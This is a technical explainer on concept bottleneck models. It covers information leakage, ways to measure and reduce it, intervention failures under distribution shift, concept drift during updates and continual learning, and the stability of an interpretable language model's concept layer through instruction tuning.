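In independent training, developers train the detector and the head separately, both on human annotations, then connect them. In sequential training, they train the detector first, freeze it, and train the head on the detector's outputs. In joint training, they train both parts at once on the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

| Training | What the head receives during training | Does the task loss change the detector? |
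|---|---|---|
| Independent | Human annotations | No |
| Sequential | The detector's outputs | No |
| Joint | The detector's outputs | Yes |

Joint training gives the detector a direct incentive to leak. Suppose a model has a single "bone spur" unit with value ĉ, the head uses ĉ itself as its prediction of severity, and both losses are squared errors. For a knee with severity y and annotation c, training minimizes

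(y − ĉ)² + λ(c − ĉ)²,

and the best value is ĉ = (y + λc)/(1 + λ). Take two knees that both have a spur (c = 1), with severities of 1.4 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the best values are 1.2 and 0.9, so the unit shows which knee is worse, although the annotations are the same. With λ = 9, they are 1.04 and 0.98. A larger λ shrinks the difference but never removes it, and a head with a larger weight could amplify what is left.

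### How a yes-or-no concept passes on more than yes or no

Leakage can also occur when the task loss never reaches the detector. Suppose developers train a detector only to recognize bone spurs and then freeze it. They train a head to tell from its output whether the joint space has narrowed, which is not among the concepts. Worn joints look a little more like joints with spurs, so the detector gives them slightly higher probabilities:

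| Bone spur | Joint space narrowed | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 0.75 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
| No | No | 0.05 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, the detector is right about every spur. If the four kinds of knee are equally common, knowing whether there is a spur doesn't help predict narrowing, so a head that received only yes or no would be right half the time. But the head receives the exact probability, and with a single cutoff at 0.85 it gets three of the four kinds right. A small neural network could get all four right by learning to answer "narrowed" above 0.85 and between 0.15 and 0.5.

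This head would respond badly to interventions. If a doctor looks at the second knee, confirms the spur and raises the spur's value from 0.75 to 1, the head changes its correct prediction to "narrowed", which is wrong.

### The first demonstration

Margeloiu had blamed joint training for leakage and suggested training the detector without the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can still occur in practice when this is done. They trained a detector on images of handwritten digits, after removing every 4 and 5. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer to both was always no. They then trained a head to tell from the detector's two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The right answers alone would allow no better than 50% accuracy, but the head reached 69%.

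They explain that a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves information about where the input lies relative to other inputs. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone can distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time.

This works even when the concepts have no meaning. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images and defined each concept by which side an image fell on. With one such concept, a head predicted whether the number shown was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy from yes-or-no values and 59.2% from the detector's probabilities. With 100 concepts, the figures were 78.3% and 92.4%. A bottleneck's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its named concepts matter to the task.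 For example, if a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease accurately from its "increased tremors" unit, tremors and the disease may still not be strongly correlated in the data.

The output function also affects leakage. On an artificial task, the true concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy and the original features 99.3%. A head trained on a detector's outputs reached 95.9% when those outputs could take any value, and 89.5% when they passed through a sigmoid.

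### Remedies that fell short

Besides training the detector without the task, Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies. One was to add an unnamed unit, hoping it would carry whatever information the named concepts lacked. They generated points with three independent coordinates, x, y and z, and trained models to tell whether at least two were positive. The sign of each coordinate was a concept.

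AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network that received only the true signs of x and y reached an AUC of only 0.875, because z decides the answer whenever those signs differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with just those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the sign of z, with an AUC of about 0.75, although z is independent of both x and y.

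The unnamed third unit did not reliably encode z. Its AUC for the sign of z averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, while the two named units still predicted that sign with an AUC of almost 0.7. Even in a model with all three concepts, each unit predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65. An incomplete set of concepts therefore makes leakage worse but isn't its only cause.

The second remedy, concept whitening, trains the model so that its concept dimensions are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with u² is zero, although u determines u². After whitening, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts about digits from any dimension they examined.

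*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the extra information to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. At the extreme, a unit's value could encode the whole image and still predict the concept perfectly. For example, the sign of the value could give the concept and its later decimals could describe the pixels.

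### Measuring leakage

Two scores express leakage as mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *Measuring What Matters* describes them as follows, with Ĉᵢ for the model's value of concept i, Cᵢ for the true value and Y for the answer:

- Concepts-task leakage is I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y), averaged over the concepts. It measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do.
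- Interconcept leakage is I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), averaged over pairs of concepts. It measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true ones do.

In the knee example, the presence of a spur carries 0 bits about narrowing and the detector's output carries 1 bit, so the concepts-task leakage is 1 bit.

*Measuring What Matters* compared four designs on both scores, with one run per design. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, and a probabilistic bottleneck represents it as a distribution. An energy-based bottleneck measures how well concepts and answers fit together.

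| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last row shows that a good score can be misleading. The energy-based model predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry extra information, but they didn't explain the answer either. The scores can also miss leakage, because they measure concepts singly or in pairs. Two units can reveal nothing about the answer separately and still determine it together. For concepts represented as vectors, researchers can only estimate the mutual information, which adds error.

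*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two tests for leakage that don't require estimating mutual information. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept annotations among the training examples, so that they are unrelated to the images and answers. If the retrained model still predicts well, information must be getting through in some other way. The second replaces the model's concept values with the true ones, which lowers accuracy if the head was relying on other information. The paper's proposed model showed no leakage in either test. A label-free bottleneck, which doesn't use human annotations, leaked strongly because its head used information about the answer in the exact concept values.

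### Swapping detectors and heads

If two models give their concepts the same meaning, the detector of one should work with the head of the other. But when a detector and head are trained together, the detector's "bone spur" output may also come to encode something about the joint space. The head adapts to this during training, so the model's accuracy looks normal. A head from another model has not adapted to it and gives wrong answers. A large drop in accuracy after swapping heads therefore shows that the detector and its original head were using the concepts to carry information that their names don't describe.

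In the knee example from the first section, the original and mixed models both gave a score of 1.6. Swapping their heads changes the score to 2 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 with the mixed units and 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 with the original units.

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) ran this test on jointly trained models. They first used images of colored shapes, with 10 concepts and five possible answers, and varied λ. The last column shows how often the detector's yes-or-no values matched the true concepts.

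| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With weak concept supervision, the models still solved the task almost perfectly, but swapping reduced their accuracy to near the 20% expected by chance. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez call this leakage, though at the two lower settings the units had largely stopped predicting their own concepts. Checking concept accuracy would have revealed that without a swap, so the swap test is more useful when the concepts look accurate.

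On photographs of 200 bird species, with λ = 1, the models identified 70.7% of the birds with their own heads and 70.2% with heads from other models. The small drop is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out leakage. All the detectors started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same photographs, so they may encode extra information in the same way. Any head could then use that information, and swapping heads would barely lower accuracy. A stricter test would swap heads between models that started from different pretrained networks.

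A model also gains little from leakage on the bird data, because the standard version assigns each species a fixed profile of 112 concepts, which already determines the answer. The heads in this study were right 99.5% of the time when they received the true concepts.

Even when the average drop is small, detectors can also give very different probabilities for the same photograph. For one image of a groove-billed ani, five detectors gave the concept "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

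To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained each detector with five heads at once and randomly hid a fifth of the concept values from each head. On the shapes with λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6%. The remaining gap is unsurprising because a detector can still settle on a code that all five of its heads learn.

### Removing the extra information

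A more direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the head. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez introduced this design, called a hard bottleneck, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the knee example, the first two outputs would become 1 and the other two would become 0, so they would no longer indicate whether the joint space had narrowed, and the head's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

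Removing leakage usually causes that loss of accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives two reasons for the gap between hard and soft bottlenecks. The concepts may not cover everything the task requires, and the detector may be too simple to represent how concepts depend on one another. To address the second problem, Havasi and colleagues let each concept's prediction depend on the ones before it.

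Some concept bottleneck models add a side channel, a set of unnamed values that go to the head along with the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that side channels improve accuracy but introduce leakage of their own. The head's answer can then depend on the unnamed values, even if every named concept is correct.

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous values but penalize the extra information in them. Their added loss pulls a unit's raw value toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when absent. The model also adds random noise, which makes small differences around those two values hard to use. The head should then have little to distinguish one knee with a spur from another.

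This also makes interventions better defined. In an ordinary bottleneck with a sigmoid, a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite raw value, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a unit's values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Almudévar and colleagues can use 3 and −3 instead. But if the concepts don't capture everything the task needs, a model that removes all other information from them must lose accuracy, as a hard bottleneck does.

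In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues propose Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the detector repeatedly with random units switched off. They report that the resulting probabilities contain no leaked information.

Concept embedding models let concepts carry extra information to improve accuracy. For each concept, the model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. An intervention selects one of the two. Because both depend on the image, the selected vector can still carry other information about it. This helps explain why these models can respond well to corrections, although *Measuring What Matters* reports that they have about twice the concepts-task leakage of an ordinary bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues argue that these models may be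 harder to interpret than ordinary bottlenecks.

### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. People can rarely list every concept a task requires. If the list is incomplete, a model that doesn't leak can't use the missing information and will often be too inaccurate to be useful.

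He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the representation to contain whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. Localization requires the information from each named concept to stay in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a loss that measures the model's error on the task when every concept is set to its true value.

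Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the added loss and a side channel of 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its accuracy rose further as he corrected its concepts. It predicted the named concepts almost as well as the independent bottleneck, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. The two models' heads also relied on similar concepts. Of the five units with the largest weights for a species, they shared 4.3 on average. Two independently trained bottlenecks shared 4.5, and the overlap fell to 2.0 when the leaky model lacked the added loss.

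The added loss was essential because, without it, some leaky models hardly responded to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can undermine interventions when the data change.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that correcting every concept is an unrealistic test, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a user will usually correct only a few. They prove that even a correct intervention can do great damage when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly.

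Their proof uses roughly this example. Let the severity of a knee be C + 3U, where C is 1 if there is a spur and U is 1 if some unlisted problem is present. An unnamed unit Z is 1 if the detector's spur value differs from U, and 0 if they match. The head computes U by comparing Z with the detector's spur value.

A knee with both problems has a severity of 4. If the detector misses the spur and outputs 0, Z is 1, and the head correctly computes U as 1 and predicts 0 + 3 = 3. If a doctor then corrects the spur value to 1, Z doesn't change. The head now computes U as 0 and predicts 1, so the correction increases the error from 1 to 3. If the detector makes such mistakes on 10% of knees, correcting them all raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

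The example is contrived, and Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned that his two conditions can't guarantee useful interventions, whose usefulness also depends on the head. The experiments are a stronger objection. Verghese and colleagues trained models with side channels on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections.

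The damage was usually small. The largest increase in task loss along the way averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase that full correction caused in models trained without the added loss. The damage tended to be greater when the concepts explained less of the task, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

Verghese and colleagues reduced it with another loss, which penalizes the model whenever correcting one more concept makes its prediction worse. The average greatest increase fell to 0.0004, and the share of orders with any harm fell to 51.4%. Making partial corrections safer barely reduced accuracy in this test, which was 78.1% compared with 78.2%.

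Even if every intervention worked, a person might not be able to tell why a leaky model gave a particular answer. In Espinosa Zarlenga's model, the 22 named concepts can be correct while the 500 unnamed units determine which of two similar species the model picks. He replies that even without leakage, a model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions if some concepts are missing. But when a head receives only 22 yes-or-no values, a person can trace even a wrong answer back to them.

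## What happens to a concept bottleneck when the data change or the model is updated?

Two kinds of change after the original training can stop a concept bottleneck from working as its labels suggest. The inputs can change while the weights stay the same, as when a hospital installs a new X-ray machine. Or the owner can retrain the model, which may change the units.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

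Koh and colleagues tested their bird model on new photographs of species it had seen in training. All photographs of a species share the same concept annotations, so a detector can score well by recognizing the species and outputting its usual attributes, without detecting any attribute separately.

To test whether detectors do this, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated 38,400 realistic images of 33 familiar bird species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to ignore such requests and draw an ordinary blue jay, so they also generated a second bird that naturally had the attribute and tied the two pictures together during the early steps of generation. They then filtered the results with a vision-language model and human annotators.

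| Who or what identified the attributes | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the old one | Concept accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, trained independently | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Separate detector for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

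Both ordinary bottlenecks reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, the model output the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay. Its "blue crown" unit was acting more like a blue jay detector, which could not be seen from the 97% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The concept embedding model's 45.7% understates its performance, because it seldom reported the missing attribute.

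The artificial look of the images probably doesn't explain the failure, because Bader and colleagues kept only species for which a separate classifier had correctly classified every unmodified generated image. Training on separate annotations for each photograph helped a little. An independently trained bottleneck then predicted the new attribute 32.8% of the time and the old one 26.4%.

### Which part of the image a concept depends on

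Another way to test a detector is to hide parts of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it, such as the tail for "tail color". A detector respects locality if its output depends only on this region.

Researchers blacked out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept and measured how much the predicted probability changed. On the bird photographs, the average change was 0.113 when they hid the relevant region and 0.107 when they hid an irrelevant one. In one photograph, hiding the whole tail did not change the prediction of its color, which the model could infer from the head and body. The gap was larger on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where the average change was 0.144 for relevant regions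 and 0.095 for irrelevant ones.

Hiding the wrong part of an image changed the detectors' output almost as much as hiding the right part. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the small change from hiding the right part, since most concepts are absent from most images and stay absent when covered. In artificial images of squares and triangles, where one shape gave no information about another, the figures were 0.500 for the right part and 0.052 for the wrong part. Those detectors mostly used the right region, although deliberately chosen changes elsewhere could still alter their output.

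Correlated concepts make it possible to predict an attribute without using the part it describes. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well this can work. Suppose s clues, such as "black head", each imply the target attribute with an error of at most α, and each clue occurs in at least a share β of images. Some detector can then infer the target from the clues alone with an error of at most

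α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them is present. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A detector could be right about 92% of the time without using the part it is named after, until the clues stop occurring together.

Raman and colleagues recommend training data with many combinations of concepts, smaller models, and designs with richer concept representations. Their evidence for the richer designs is mixed. On birds, a concept embedding model's predictions were steadier, but hiding the relevant part moved them by 0.035, about as much as hiding an irrelevant part (0.034). A probabilistic bottleneck did better on COCO, where hiding the relevant part moved predictions by 0.024 and hiding an irrelevant part moved them by 0.008.

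### When human corrections stop working

When a model predicts the wrong concepts for an unfamiliar input, a person can correct them by hand. But in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that these corrections can fail if the head also receives information beyond the named concepts. They call this failure leakage poisoning. The extra information comes from the image, so an unfamiliar image can give it values that the head never received in training, and correcting a concept doesn't remove them.

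Suppose a head computes the severity of a knee problem as 2c + r, where c is the "bone spur" value and r is leaked information that normally lies between −1 and 1. Noise in a new X-ray pushes r to −6. A doctor sees the spur and sets c to 1, but the score is 2 − 6 = −4. A knee with a spur should score between 1 and 3. If the head used only c, the same correction would have given 2.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with only a quarter of the usual concepts. They added random specks to up to a tenth of each image's values, then corrected every concept.

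| Model | Clean images, no corrections | Noisy images, no corrections | Clean images, all corrected | Noisy images, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 56.5% | 5.4% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 6.8% | 92.1% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 11.6% | 96.6% | 90.4% |

The ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on clean and noisy images because corrections replace each concept with a fixed number, so the head receives the same inputs. Leaked information made the concept embedding model more accurate on clean images but less accurate on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that a corrected model should do at least as well as a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. Such a classifier scored 87.6% here. On a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes, the true attributes were enough to identify every animal, but the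 concept embedding model identified only 44.8% of the noisy images after a person had corrected every attribute.

MixCEM, their proposed fix, limits the leaked information when the model is uncertain. Like a concept embedding model, it has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, but these are fixed for all images. To each it adds a vector r(x) computed from the image x:

fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × r(x).

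Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the leaked part disappears. At p = 0.99, H is about 0.08 and 92% of the leaked part remains. In the knee example, an uncertainty of 0.95 would reduce the contribution of r from −6 to −0.3, so the corrected score would be 1.7.

Training also penalizes errors the model makes when given only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, and it randomly drops the image-specific vectors. The head therefore learns to work without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found similar benefits with blurring and other kinds of shift.

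MixCEM makes corrections more useful, but without them it still identified only 11.6% of the birds in noisy images. It also depends on the detector being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Noise raised uncertainty in the paper's tests, but a detector might confidently label a yellow-crowned blue jay's crown as blue, and the leaked information would then pass through almost unchanged. And if an image is too degraded for even an expert to recognize a concept, nobody can correct the detector's prediction.

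### Updating a bottleneck without new labels

Instead of correcting individual predictions, an owner can update the model for the new data. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025), in *CONDA*, do this without human labels. Their models start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns an image x into a list of features φ(x). The foundation model stays frozen, and the prediction is

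W C φ(x) + b.

Each row of C is a concept vector, which turns the features into a score for one concept. The head consists of the weights W and the constants b. For each batch of new images, two ordinary classifiers built on the same features guess the answers, and the more confident guess serves as a provisional label. CONDA then updates the bottleneck in three steps:

1. It moves the concept vectors until the concept scores for each class resemble those in the original data, with a penalty for moving far from the original vectors.
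2. It retrains the head on the provisional labels, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or zero.
3. It adds a few new concept vectors, with their own weights in the head, to capture what the original list missed.

The largest gain, about 28 points, came on Waterbirds. In its training photographs, waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land, and in the test photographs the backgrounds are reversed. One bottleneck's accuracy was 97.8% on the original kind of data, 32.0% on the reversed kind and 60.7% after the update. Random guessing would give 50%. The updated bottleneck's accuracy was close to the 61.1% scored by the foundation model alone, which was one of the classifiers that supplied its labels. When the update used perfect labels, the bottleneck reached 95.4%.

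Poor provisional labels can make the model worse. On very noisy photographs of cats and dogs, moving the concept vectors and retraining the head lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

### Do the updated concepts mean the same thing?

Moving the concept vectors can keep a unit's label accurate or make it wrong. If noise lowers the score for "stripes" on every zebra, adjusting the vector may restore the unit's response to stripes. But on Waterbirds, the concepts in the images have changed. Suppose the features are just the amount of water and the amount of land, and the "water" concept vector is (1, 0). A waterbird over water has features (1, 0) and scores 1, while one over land has features (0, 1) and scores 0. The first step is meant to bring waterbirds' scores back to about 1. Changing the vector to (0, 1) would do that, but the "water" unit would then detect land.

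The penalty for moving the vectors limits this. When Choi and colleagues used a weak penalty on Waterbirds and applied only the first step, accuracy on the worse class fell almost to zero. With a strong penalty, the first step had little effect, and the gains came from the head and the new concepts.

Retraining the head does not change the units but changes how they affect the answer. After the update, land concepts counted in favor of "waterbird", and Choi and colleagues present this as a successful adaptation to the new data. The units' labels can still be right, and a person reading the weights can see that the model relies on the background, which may be a reason not to trust the model.

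The added concepts start without names. To name them, an automatic procedure compares each concept's scores on the new images with how well candidate captions match those images, and accepts a caption if the similarity is above 0.8. On Waterbirds, it named three of the five new concepts "feathers", "wings" and "beak", although the original list had no bird parts. Choi and colleagues did not check the original units against human annotations after the update, so their results don't establish whether those units kept their roles.

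### How much do concept bottlenecks forget?

Continual learning trains a model on a series of tasks, usually without access to the earlier data. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* on birds and on other animals, adding new classes and concepts in each phase. They compared an ordinary bottleneck with their own method, CONCIL. The table shows accuracies after the second and ninth phases, and forgetting rates averaged over the phases.

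| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Concept forgetting | Class forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary | 73.6% → 65.0% | 61.2% → 15.1% | −0.008 | 0.815 |
| Birds, CONCIL | 82.3% → 82.0% | 62.9% → 60.4% | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| Animals, ordinary | 92.6% → 74.9% | 76.0% → 17.9% | 0.277 | 0.937 |
| Animals, CONCIL | 97.1% → 97.0% | 87.4% → 85.5% | 0.004 | 0.103 |

The ordinary bottleneck forgot far more about classes than about concepts. A likely reason is that many old concepts reappear in later training data, whereas the old classes never do. For example, a new species still has a wing color, so its annotations keep training the "wing color" units. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the model would retain concepts if it were fine-tuned on the task alone, without concept annotations.

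The near-zero concept forgetting on birds is also less reassuring than it looks. In the tests by Bader and colleagues, the separate detectors almost never detected the changed attributes but still scored 79.4% on ordinary photographs, presumably because most birds lack most of the attributes. If most attributes are also marked absent in the annotations that Lai and colleagues used, a unit with 74% accuracy may have learned little about its concept and so had little to forget.

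CONCIL avoids most forgetting by freezing the feature extractor after the first phase and solving for the concept layer directly. Let Zᵢ be the matrix of features in phase i and Cᵢ the matrix of concept annotations. The weights are

(Σ ZᵢᵀZᵢ + λI)⁻¹ (Σ ZᵢᵀCᵢ),

where λ limits the size of the weights and I is the identity matrix. The sums run over all phases so far, and the method can update the solution from a compact summary without storing old images. The result is the same as if the layer had learned from all the data at once, which Lai and colleagues call "absolute knowledge memory".

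This memory includes annotation mistakes. The method enters zero for any concept that a phase doesn't annotate, so if "white belly" is added in the third phase, the formula treats every bird from earlier phases as if it had no white belly. The guarantee is also weaker for the head, because its summary includes concept values computed by earlier versions of the concept layer.

In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model instead of human annotations to score how well each image matches each concept. To prevent concept drift, in which a unit comes to respond to something other than what its name describes, they record the old units' outputs on the new images and penalize changes to those outputs. The penalty is computed only on the new images, so if none of them shows feathers, a unit's response to feathers may change without being penalized.

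The head must also still classify old classes correctly when their images are no longer available. Javadi and colleagues create substitute features for an old class by taking the features of a similar new class, subtracting that class's average and adding the old class's average. Their method was 36% more accurate on average than earlier interpretable methods for continual learning. In one example, over four phases, the head kept the concepts that count in favor of "tree swallow" and added others that count against it. The explanation for a class can therefore change even if every concept keeps its meaning.

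### How a maintainer could notice drift

The simplest check is to score every concept on the same labeled images before and after each update. Because the images stay the same, a drop in a concept's score points to a change in the model. This check can't detect a change in the inputs, so the maintainer also needs to label a fresh sample from current use now and then.

For each concept, the maintainer should record how often the unit activates when the concept is present and how often it activates when the concept is absent, since overall accuracy can be high even for a unit that almost never activates. The labeled images should include unusual combinations, like those in SUB. They should also include enough examples of rare concepts, because with only 20 positive images, two more misses lower the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

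Repeating the same interventions after each update shows whether the head still uses the concepts in the same way. Suppose changing "bone spur" from 0 to 1 used to raise the severity score by 2 and now raises it by 0.5. If the unit still detects spurs as well as before, its label is still right but the head gives it less weight. Correcting all the concepts on both familiar and current images can reveal leakage poisoning. If both sets have the same mix of cases and the model does much worse on the current images, leaked information is probably interfering with its predictions.

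When a unit fails, the network may still contain the information that unit needs. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studies this in continual learning, using features found by sparse autoencoders instead of a concept bottleneck. It sorts concepts into retained, seemingly deleted, recovered, decodable and lost. A maintainer could check for this in a bottleneck by retraining only the detector's last layer on annotated examples. If that restores the unit, the maintainer should repeat the interventions, because the head may have adapted to the unit's faulty values.

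## Do language models built to be interpretable stay so through instruction tuning?

Most of the concept bottlenecks described so far classify images. Language models usually go through more stages of training. After pretraining, developers often add a shorter mid-training stage on selected data, then instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations to answer requests. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured the concepts in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B after each of these stages. The model has about 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

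### How the concept layer works

The concept layer sits just before the model's last step, which turns the transformer's hidden state h into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The layer splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, comes from the known concepts, where kᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the model detects concept i, and Kᵢ is a vector the model has learned for that concept. The second part, û, has the same form but uses 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains.

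The last step is linear, so each token's logit splits in the same way:

logit of token y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y holds the weights for that token. For example, a logit of 4.0 for "court" might consist of 1.8 from a "criminal law" concept, 0.4 from other known concepts, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the residual.

This split would be possible even if the concepts meant nothing. Madsen and colleagues therefore add three losses to the language-modeling loss:

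- The *concept loss* compares the known concepts with labels. Each label applies to a chunk of text, not to a single token, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k), taken over the chunk's hidden tokens. Values of 0.5 and 0.6 on two tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts. This shrinks the residual.
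- The *independence loss* penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones already carry.

Training also drops the residual at random so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. During pretraining, the layer often used the correct concepts instead of the model's own predictions, which limits concept leakage. Mid-training phased out this substitution.

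The concept names come from an automatic pipeline. A language model tagged 44 million chunks of text, and clustering and merging reduced the tags to the final list. A smaller model then labeled the training data. In a test with 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of each concept and rated how well different names fit them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The names seem to fit the labeled text, but the test didn't examine Steerling-8B's own units.

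### The measurements at each stage

Madsen and colleagues used four measures. Concept contribution is the share of a logit's size that comes from known and unknown concepts:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The concept alignment measure uses a sample of known concepts and the tokens whose logits each concept's vector raises most. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The other two measures are the concept loss and the independence loss on text held out from training.

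| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Instruction tuning slightly improved contribution and alignment, but the independence loss rose by 85%. The paper's text describes this change as a decrease, but its interpretation, that known and unknown concepts overlap more, fits the rise in the table.

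Madsen and colleagues say it is unclear why tuning changed these figures, but they offer a hypothesis. In ordinary text, neighboring chunks tend to share concepts, but an assistant's answer may involve different concepts from the user's question, which would make concepts harder to predict. Answers also tend to be more direct, so their concepts may show more clearly in the output.

Overlap weakens interventions. Suppose 1.0 of the 1.5 that unknown concepts add to the logit for "court" also reflects criminal law. Setting the "criminal law" concept to zero removes 1.8 from the logit but leaves that 1.0 in place, because it comes from the unknown concepts.

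The rise doesn't necessarily mean more overlap, because the loss measures covariance, not correlation, and so also rises when the vectors get longer. If k̂ and û both became 17% longer and stayed equally correlated, the loss would rise by roughly the observed amount, since 1.17⁴ is about 1.87. Measuring the correlation on the same text before and after tuning would distinguish the two explanations.

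The improvements are also hard to interpret. A gain of 0.04 in alignment on a sample of concepts could easily be noise. Concept contribution includes unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on known ones. It also ignores whether each term is positive or negative. If known concepts add 10 to a logit, unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 19/20, or 95%, although the residual supplies half of the final value of 2.

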